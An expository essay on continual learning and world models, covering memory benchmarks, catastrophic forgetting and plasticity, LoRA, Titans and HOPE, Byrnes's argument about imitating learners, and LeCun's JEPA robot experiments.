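| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The model's own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
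| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | The model's own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory. The table supports this for notes and ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. It doesn't for Mem0, which tied with the full history, and the difference between Sonnet's first two rows is well within the margin of error. Sonnet with its full history also had the highest reward, closing 22.3% of the distance between GPT-5.4's score without memory and the maximum.

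The results varied widely between series. Sonnet with its full history clearly learned to forecast sales and keep track of the transmitters, but it gained almost nothing at poker, in the disease studies or in the code repository. The repository result bears on the argument between Patel and Amodei. Parth Asawa, who leads the project, says in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that the score there depends on how many commands the agent needs to reach a correct solution. A programmer would stop exploring the whole codebase after a task or two. Sonnet had its earlier exploration in its context but became hardly any more efficient. Reading the codebase may tell a model what it needs to know, as Amodei says, but Sonnet didn't make good use of its earlier reading in this test.

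The models also had trouble revising what they had learned. Some settled on a wrong explanation early and kept to it despite feedback that their answers were incorrect. Asawa says they struggled to adjust after the database migration, even when explicitly told about the change. A workplace assistant with this problem would keep applying last year's policy after it had been replaced.

To separate keeping old lessons from learning new ones, the researchers measured how well a system did on the first problem after each change in the environment, before it had any new feedback, and how well it did afterwards. Sonnet's notes were the best method for carrying lessons across a change, but Sonnet adapted more slowly when it used them. With the full history, GPT-5.4 adapted within each phase but carried almost nothing over to the next. Notes and full histories seem to fail in different ways, so combining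 them might work better than using either alone.

The benchmark provides only limited evidence about Patel's claim. The series contain tens of problems, far fewer than an editor handles in six months. The maximum reward may also be out of reach, because any learner new to the database has to spend a few queries on the first questions, so a gain of 25% could be a larger share of what is achievable. And the researchers tested no system that updates its weights, so the poor results for context-based memory don't show that another kind of memory would do better.

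There are already signs that retraining helps. According to Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable, managing its own memory, outperformed Opus and Sonnet on it. Vincent Sunn Chen, who interviewed Asawa, says Anthropic attributed this partly to the model distilling general rules into its memory. Higher reward alone wouldn't prove that Fable learns more, since a stronger model gets a higher reward anyway. Asawa expects developers to fix many of the brittle failures of context management during 2026, but bets that systems that update their weights will eventually do better.

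### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues object to the whole approach. They use the term "capability contortions" for when a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness, which can make the system seem more general than it is. Their main example is using huge context windows in place of long-term memory. They consider this inefficient and expensive, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Their other example is retrieval, which they argue hides two weaknesses: models can't reliably recall what they learned in training, and they have no lasting memory of their own experience that they can update.

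Their memory scores, each out of 10, reflect this distinction.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned their retrieval points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and none for avoiding hallucinations. The storage questions involve modest tasks, such as recalling the name of a person the system met yesterday, recalling a grocery list, or preparing a balance sheet in a format agreed earlier in the week. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so these zeros are for models from 2025 and earlier.

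A current chatbot that keeps notes could probably produce the grocery list. Whether it should earn the points depends on whether we count the notes as part of the system. People use notebooks too, but a person who lost theirs would still know most of their job, while a model without its notes would know only what it knew on its first day. That difference matters much less under the work-based definitions of AGI, since an employer can make sure the notes don't get lost.

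The prediction about days and weeks of context is easier to test. The memory estimate above supports the complaint about expense, but better hardware can make 4.9 TB cheaper, and the PRO-LONG results show that a searchable record can sometimes replace a long context. The code repository result is better evidence for Hendrycks and colleagues, because Sonnet had access to the relevant experience and still didn't become more efficient. But developers have only recently begun to train models to learn from a series of tasks, and Asawa says that nobody had optimised the models for revising their beliefs. Such failures could therefore come from the training as easily as from the architecture.

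## Learning by changing the weights

Asawa is betting on systems that update their weights. A developer could easily start training a released model further, for example by running a few training steps on each day's conversations, but those steps can disrupt the model's other knowledge.

### How new training overwrites old knowledge

A training step changes each weight w according to

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

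where L is the error on the current examples and η is the step size. Nothing in the rule refers to earlier examples. Take a tiny network that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Now it has to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Its current answer is 1, and only the first weight affects it, so training raises that weight to 3. The new answer is right, but the answer to (1, 1) is now 3 + 1 = 4.

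Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. With weights of 3 and −1, the network would have answered both questions correctly, so it had enough capacity for both. It forgot because the second round of training included no example that would have exposed the error on the first question. In a language model, many weights contribute to many subjects, so training it on one customer's files could make its Spanish worse.

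Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the most common way to make substantial updates has been to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Freezing the weights also protects the model from hostile users, who could otherwise teach it to be racist, as the magazine Transformer notes. The magazine also quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warns that safety tests run before release might no longer be valid if the weights keep changing.

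Researchers disagree about how badly large models forget. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues the opposite in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* He points out that developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. Wider networks forget less, partly because the changes that different tasks require overlap less, and pre-training also reduces forgetting. Some of the knowledge that seems lost remains in the network's earlier layers, and retraining the output layers can recover it.

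Lampinen's argument shows that forgetting is manageable when developers choose the data and check the result. A model that learned from whatever its user did each day would have no such supervision.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave networks thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 examples to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling accuracy meant a network was losing its ability to learn. Conventional networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

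In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five more classes of picture at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. Forgetting couldn't explain this, because the network kept training on the old classes as well. A simulated ant-like robot, trained with a standard algorithm that developers also use on language models, did much worse. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

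The researchers found that many of the networks' units had stopped responding to almost any input or had become near copies of one another. A network starts with random weights, which give its units variety, and long training uses that variety up. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm exempts a new unit from replacement for a while, because its score also starts at zero. In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

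Dohare and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that sustained learning needs a random component. A penalty that keeps the weights small, with no randomness, let a network go on improving for at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks, though it worked less well for the robot. Both remedies change the training rule but not the architecture, and the researchers say the problem isn't inherent in neural networks.

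Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars. Lampinen thinks language models already have some protection against the problem, including layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. But normalisation made the problem worse in the networks Dohare and colleagues tested, so findings from one kind of network may not carry over to another.

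### Updating an ordinary model

The oldest defence against forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training. In the two-weight network, alternating between the two inputs brings the weights to 3 and −1. Replay takes more storage and compute as the number of things to protect grows. Developers can also penalise changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on, or changes to the model's original predictions.

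Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If the weights of a layer form a matrix W, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But further training of the same adapter can overwrite what it learned before, and such a small addition can hold only so much. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

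Another way to limit the damage is sparse memory fine-tuning, which uses a network with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. It trains only the slots that are active much more often for the new material than for ordinary text. Learning a fact about a new customer then changes slots that are rarely used for Spanish grammar. Unlike replay and adapters, this method requires a modest redesign, because a standard transformer has no such table.

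All these methods need suitable training examples. The transcript of a day's work is a poor example because training on it teaches the model to predict the whole transcript, including the mistakes. With SEAL, a method from MIT, the model writes its own training examples from new material, and reinforcement learning rewards it for examples that lead to better answers after training. In context distillation, a model answers questions with the lessons in its context, then trains to give the same answers without them. If Patel's corrections improve a model's editing within a session, context distillation could carry that improvement over to the next session.

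Lampinen thinks notes, retrieval and distillation together may be enough. But developers can't distil every context into a model, and there is no universal method for transferring what a model has learned in one context to others.

### Titans and memory driven by surprise

Researchers at Google have instead built a learner into the network. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network M whose weights serve as the memory and keep changing as the model reads. Each token produces a key k and a value v, as in attention, and M learns to return v when it receives k. Its error is

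ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

and after each token it updates itself by

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the memory's prediction is far off, so Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise. θ sets how much the new surprise counts. η carries some recent surprise forward, so the memory also records what follows a surprising event. α erases a share of the old contents.

Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 5. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 5) = −10. With θ = 0.1 and no erasure, the weight rises to 1. If the same pair appears again and η is 0.5, the gradient is −8, S is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and the weight rises to 2.3. A weight that was already 5, with no earlier surprise to carry forward, would not change.

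During pre-training, the rest of the network learns how to set α, η and θ for each token, and so learns what is worth storing. Developers then freeze everything except the memory. In one variant, the model splits a long text into segments. For each segment, it retrieves relevant information from the memory, and attention processes the two together. Unlike a KV cache, the memory doesn't grow with the length of the text.

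The models had between 170 million and 760 million weights and trained on up to 30 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. At the largest size, the best version reached a perplexity of 18.6 on Wikipedia text, against 25.2 for a transformer. An earlier hybrid of attention and recurrent memory had already reached 19.9, so most of that improvement didn't depend on the new update rule. Titans had a clearer advantage at finding one piece of information in a long text. In the hardest version of that test, at 16,000 tokens, the variant that works by segments succeeded 95% of the time, while three rival recurrent models scored zero. Removing erasure cut accuracy on long texts from 93% to 86%.

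These tests show that the module can retain information from a text, but not that it can learn a skill. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the system and confirmed that the memory helps with language, product recommendations and forecasting. But updating only the memory while the rest of the network stayed frozen wasn't enough for meaningful learning during use.

### HOPE and learning at several speeds

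*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a more ambitious follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a transformer as a system with only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change during use. The paper contrasts this with the human brain, which works on many timescales.

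Their model, HOPE, replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that each block keeps its weights fixed while it reads a chunk of text, then makes one update from everything it has accumulated. In simplified form, block i with a chunk length of Cᵢ tokens changes by

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − η Σ ∇ℓₜ

where the sum runs over the last Cᵢ tokens. With chunks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, reading 10,000 tokens would change the fastest block 100 times and the slowest once. Fast blocks pick up new material quickly but lose it sooner. Slow blocks keep it for longer, and the model can partly recover from them what the fast ones have lost. The full version of HOPE also replaces attention with a form of the Titans memory that learns to modify its own update rule.

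The largest HOPE model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It beat transformers on standard language tests, but transformers remained better at recalling details from short texts. For other experiments, the researchers replaced the feed-forward layers of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. An ordinary model lost most of the first language when it learned the second, while a version with three update speeds kept nearly all of it.

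Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the training data and design the schedule for updating each part of the model. A system that learned as humans do would gather its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced and learn from it without forgetting what it already knew.

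The language result looks better than "a little bit less", since the model kept nearly everything, but the test covered only two languages. HOPE also did well at learning new categories without losing old ones. Most research on continual learning uses tests of that kind, and *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) warns that methods that pass them often fail elsewhere. None of these results address Liu's point about gathering data. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz whether his work was enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it.

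Nobody seems to have published a test at the scale of a leading product. The roboticist Chris Paxton compared HOPE's size with Gemini 3 Pro's estimated trillion weights and considered HOPE far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned Titans as something future Gemini models could incorporate, but his remark doesn't establish whether any has.

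### Whether a frozen model can imitate a learner

Developers could avoid all this if a model learned how to learn during training, then learned new things in its context window while its weights stayed fixed. In-context learning already works this way on a small scale. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that this approach can't be extended very far.

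Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights as it goes. Developers train a transformer to predict the program's moves during a million steps of learning, then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the original program would. To do so, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of updates to another network's weights in the temporary numbers it computes for each token. An ideal learner that searched through every possible program could find the original learning algorithm, but training a transformer only searches through transformers. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

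He accepts that a language model could in principle emulate any computer, so his claim is about what is practical. A rough calculation supports him. If a network has a million weights and each one changes a million times, that makes 10¹² changes. A language model that recorded each change as one token, at 100 tokens a second, would need more than 300 years.

But a model wouldn't have to copy the weights if it could express the same lessons more compactly. In the discussion below the essay, one reader argued that written reasoning carries results from a network's last layers back to its first, so a model could work out a new concept, write down a good explanation and build on it. In reply, Byrnes imagined developers removing everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model would make no progress,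 because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and each pass through the network would have to rebuild the whole chain of concepts in a limited number of layers. The model's own notes wouldn't help, because it would understand them no better than the textbooks.

The reader replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, and the dispute can't be settled without that experiment or a similar one.

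Some researchers have tried to build what Byrnes thinks is impractical. Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. In this method, a transformer trains on records of reinforcement-learning agents improving at their tasks, then receives a new task with its weights fixed. If it has acquired the agents' method of learning, its performance should improve as its context fills.

Byrnes objects that this research doesn't distinguish between a student that has learned how to learn and one that has learned what the teacher found out. Suppose you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then you beat the same opponent on your second attempt. You have learned the opponent's weak point from your friend, but you may be no better at finding weak points. Byrnes suggests cutting off the training records before the teacher reaches its best play, to see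 whether the student overtakes the teacher.

A reader offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample but later conceded that the relevant graph didn't show the student beating the best play it had observed. The reader's other example, OmniRL, is harder to dismiss. It trained on artificially generated tasks and adapted to standard test problems of a different kind, although it didn't surpass good conventional learners. Another reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a strategy for choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning up to step 100. A network with fixed weights can apparently apply a simple learning method in new situations, but these cases are far from the years of accumulated learning that Byrnes has in mind.

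Even if Byrnes is right, his argument only counts against models with frozen weights, not against an ordinary transformer that regularly trains on its own experience. He leaves that possibility out of the essay, though he says in the comments that he doesn't expect language models to keep inventing useful concepts and training them into their own weights.

### A world too large for a fixed model

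Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the study on plasticity, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. They explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. What a model has learned is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to its own part of the world. When Sutton was discussing investment with his interviewers, for example, he cared what they were thinking, which no dataset could have contained.

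Many developers hope to cover more of the world with synthetic data, which programs or models generate. Javed replies that people have to know what to generate. To simulate a drone that navigates by echoes, as bats do, engineers would first need experts to work out how it should behave. They wouldn't need those experts if the drone learned from its own flights. When an interviewer pointed out that self-driving cars have learned successfully in simulators, Javed answered that large teams had to keep correcting those simulators against the real world. He wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it.

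The hypothesis is a good argument against a system that can't adapt at all, but it doesn't show where the adaptation must happen. A model can also find out what an investor thinks by asking and keeping the answer in its context. Javed accepts that context can hold part of what an agent learns but thinks some changes are too deep for context to handle. He cites people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

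Oak Lab plans to give each weight its own step size, which the system also learns, so that a new example barely changes most of the network. Continual backpropagation would then supply new units for learning new things. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than add this to an existing one, because the step sizes are learned during training. The long-term target is to run a trillion weights on 20 watts, which he says is impossible with current hardware but might be feasible in five to ten years.

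Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. His study with Dohare doesn't establish that, because it measured plasticity and, in the experiment with 100 classes, the network kept training on the old classes. He says the company hopes to achieve a much better form of continual learning in the next couple of years. If it succeeds, the breakthrough will be in training, and the network could still be a transformer.

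### What is still missing, and who could afford it

Lampinen thinks that researchers focused on forgetting for too long and that current models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as that much practice would suggest. Lampinen adds that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal, since a model can contribute to mathematics even if it learns new areas less efficiently than a mathematician does.

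A reader of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* blames the training data, because models learn from books, PDFs and other finished documents, which rarely show somebody failing, receiving feedback and improving. If so, Titans may be able to learn more during use than its tests have shown, because nobody has trained it on examples of such learning.

The training method therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the network. Ordinary networks can retain old knowledge when developers mix old examples into the new training data, and small ones can keep their ability to learn under a modified training rule. None of the published results for Titans or HOPE shows a skill that a conventional transformer couldn't acquire through retraining. Developers still lack a reliable way to turn raw experience into lessons that a model can build on. Lampinen leaves open the possibility that this will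 require a more fundamental change, such as removing the sharp boundary between context and weights, as HOPE attempts to do.

Cost is a separate obstacle, and its size depends on whether users can share the same weights. A provider normally serves many people from one copy. Each time the chips read that copy from memory, they can produce a token for everyone in the batch. If each user has different weights, the chips must read a separate copy for each. Personal copies of Llama 3 70B for 1,000 users, at 140 GB each, would need 140 TB. Adapters with 0.4% as many weights would need only about 0.55 TB in total. By this measure, HOPE is harder to serve than Titans, because nearly all of its weights can change during use.

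A personal copy of the weights would be too expensive for a casual chatbot user, but it might easily pay for itself in a system doing the work of an engineer who costs over $200,000 a year. The copy would take up 140 GB, one thirty-fifth the size of the 4.9 TB cache needed to keep 500 days of work in context.

The closest thing to continual learning in a deployed product avoids this cost by giving everyone the same weights. Javed's examples are Tab and Composer, two models from the coding company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the model in a single batch, which also limits the damage any one example can do. But a programmer who wants to teach the model a personal habit has to compete with everyone else's data. A model trained this way could learn the general preferences of video editors, but Patel wants one that learns his own.

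## Prediction of the physical world

A robot clearing a table has to predict that tilting a full glass will spill it, and that pulling the bottom plate from a stack will topple the rest. LeCun thinks generative models won't learn to make such predictions well, however much text or video they train on. He proposed an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), and in November 2025 he told Meta he was leaving to develop it at a new company, AMI Labs.

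In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says he aims for "advanced machine intelligence", the kind people and animals have, which includes understanding the physical world and planning in it. He thinks this needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. He rejects the word "general" because human intelligence is itself specialised, and his target differs from AGI in all the senses described earlier. Someone who defines AGI by cognitive work alone could accept all of this and still expect a language model to qualify as AGI.

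### Why video is harder than text

LeCun accepts that prediction works for text, where a model can give each of perhaps 100,000 tokens its own probability. A video model can't do that for every possible next frame, because even at 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible colour images has more than 470,000 digits.

That number alone isn't a strong argument. There are even more possible texts of 100,000 tokens, and language models handle them by predicting one token at a time. Video generators also avoid listing every possible frame. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until one plausible frame is left.

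LeCun's argument about which details are worth predicting is stronger. In a film of a tree on a windy day, a model can predict where the trunk will be but not the position of each leaf. Generative training still penalises errors on the leaves, so the model uses capacity on details that it can't predict and that rarely matter. If the model has to give a single answer, it may also average the possible outcomes into a blurry image. For example, a pencil balanced on its tip may fall left or right, and the average is a faint pencil on both sides. Scientists avoid such problems by choosing a more abstract description. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature, without the positions of individual molecules.

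The other half of the case is about action. LeCun wants a world model that takes the state of the world s and an action a and predicts the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

An agent with such a model can predict the results of possible actions and choose the ones that lead to its goal. (According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), some researchers use the term "world model" for a narrow component that predicts states and rewards, while others use it for a general simulator.) LeCun says a pure language model doesn't search for an answer this way, and he considers generating many answers and picking the best a very primitive form of search. He wants systems to search among abstract states instead of words. His description of language models fits a model that answers immediately better than it fits a reasoning model, which can backtrack.

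### A child's first four years

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. As Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In other talks he has backed this up with a rough calculation. A large model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of public text, at about 3 bytes each:

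3 × 10¹³ × 3 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By this estimate, one child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the model was trained on. The rate per fibre is only a guess, though, and if it is off by a factor of ten, so is the child's total.

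Counting bytes also treats them as equally useful. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and by LeCun's own argument a good learner should discard most of the detail. Text is much denser because writers have already picked out what they thought worth saying, including things nobody can see. People who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence, though they can still learn about objects by touch.

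The calculation also leaves out what the child does. LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw toys from a highchair and watch them fall, which is an experiment as well as an observation. And some models have already trained on far more video than any child has seen. The main model in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored at Meta, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, although at low resolution. Nvidia's video generator Cosmos trained on 20 million hours. Neither handles a cup as reliably as a four-year-old, so the amount of visual data can't explain the gap by itself.

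### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns an observation x, such as a video frame, into a set of numbers called an embedding. A predictor P takes that embedding and an action a, and predicts the embedding of the next observation y. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, averaged over the data, as

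L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR(E)

The first term measures the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings, without comparing pixels. Suppose a camera films a robot pushing a cup in front of a tree. The encoder can keep the error low by recording the cup's position and omitting the leaves, which P couldn't have predicted.

An even easier way to lower the error is for E to give every image the same embedding, say all zeros. P can then always predict zeros and be right, though neither has learned anything. Researchers call this collapse. The second term, R, prevents it by penalising embeddings that don't spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A constant embedding has no spread, so it gets a large penalty.

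Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used this penalty in *LeWorldModel* to train a small JEPA directly from pixels. They report that their training objective has one setting to tune, while the only comparable method had six. Their model has 15 million weights and trains on a single chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, with competitive results on simple control tasks.

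V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse differently. Part of each video is hidden, and the model predicts the embeddings of the missing patches. A second encoder supplies the correct embeddings. Its weights w̄ slowly follow the weights w of the main one,

w̄ ← m w̄ + (1 − m) w

with m close to 1. Training never adjusts this second encoder directly, so the model can't lower its error simply by moving the target towards its prediction.

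Abstraction doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty. The encoder can ignore leaves, but if the robot has to catch the falling pencil, the encoder must represent which way the pencil falls. A JEPA that gives only one prediction may then output a meaningless average of the embeddings for the two possible directions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that predicts probabilities instead, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

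### Planning with imagined actions

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The data included the gripper's position, from which they computed each action, but no rewards and no labels for which attempts succeeded.

The planner receives a picture g of the goal, such as a cup in its new place, and looks for the actions that minimise

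‖ẑ(a₁ … a_T) − E(g)‖₁

where ẑ is the embedding that the model predicts after T actions. It samples hundreds of random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the best few and samples again near those. After several rounds the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again, so it can correct a prediction that turned out wrong.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations, and, in one laboratory, with a version of Cosmos that they had trained further on robot data. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory.

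| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while evaluating only 80 candidates per round. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 800 per round and took 16 seconds per action, which makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. At Cosmos's speed, the robot would take over an hour to move one cup.

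These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers helped the system. For picking up and placing objects, they gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and it switched between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system planned only one action ahead. JEPA's predictions also get worse as it feeds them back in to look further ahead, so it too has the compounding errors that LeCun criticizes in language models.

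### What larger models added

Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and co-founded AMI Labs, has said that the company is still researching and building, and has given no product plans or dates, according to TechCrunch comments relayed in Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The largest later test came from Meta in October 2026. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. The data included about 15,000 hours of video, close to the total time a four-year-old has been awake, with 6,692 hours of recorded action.

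They found that prediction error fell predictably with C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that remains however large C becomes. With the values fitted for a real robot arm in unfamiliar scenes, the error falls from about 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations to about 0.22 at 10²³, and E is also about 0.22. More computation would therefore help very little without a change in the data or the training method.

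In simulation, skills appeared in a consistent order as computation grew. Models needed about 10²⁰ operations to learn to move the arm, about 3 × 10²⁰ to move it while holding an object, between 10²¹ and 10²² to get round an obstacle, and about 10²² to push an object towards a target. The pushing test was lenient, since any movement towards the target counted as success.

At first, results on the obstacle task showed no clear trend, and small models often beat large ones. During training, the models had predicted only two steps ahead from their own output. Zholus and colleagues increased this to ten steps in the final phase and used sharper images, without changing the network. The larger models then outperformed the smaller ones, and the estimated lower limit on the error fell.

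On a real robot, RoboJEPA planned towards a single final picture, without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2 used. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0-FAST and π0.5, two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence. Such models start from a generative model of images and text and learn from demonstrations to generate a robot's movements.

| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick up and place |
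|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The generative models did best at the hardest task and worst at the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because the word "lift" is rare in the demonstrations, which mostly show objects being picked up and placed. They warn against comparing the models directly, because the π models received written instructions instead of a picture and had extra training on data from this type of robot. RoboJEPA also needs several chips and several seconds to make a plan, which is too slow to catch a falling object.

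### World models inside language models

Critics of LeCun reply that a model can predict tokens and still represent the world those tokens describe. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) relies mainly on Othello-GPT, a transformer that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers then used a linear probe, a simple formula, to read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors, and the probe was right more than 99% of the time. In related experiments, Li and colleagues altered the model's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using that representation to predict moves.

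Other researchers have found similar structure in chess-playing models, and representations of places and dates in Meta's Llama 2. These findings count against the claim that token prediction teaches a model only surface patterns in text. But Othello is an easier case than the physical world, because the list of moves determines the board exactly, while a description of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything in the room.

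An internal map can also be less coherent than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) tested transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always produced valid routes, but the street map reconstructed from those routes included impossible streets, some of which crossed over others. Occasional forced detours reduced the success rate of a model trained on shortest routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Models trained on random journeys had a much more accurate map, presumably because they had seen more ways to get from one place to another.

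*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar weakness. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. When they trained it further to give the force on each planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fit its answers also changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

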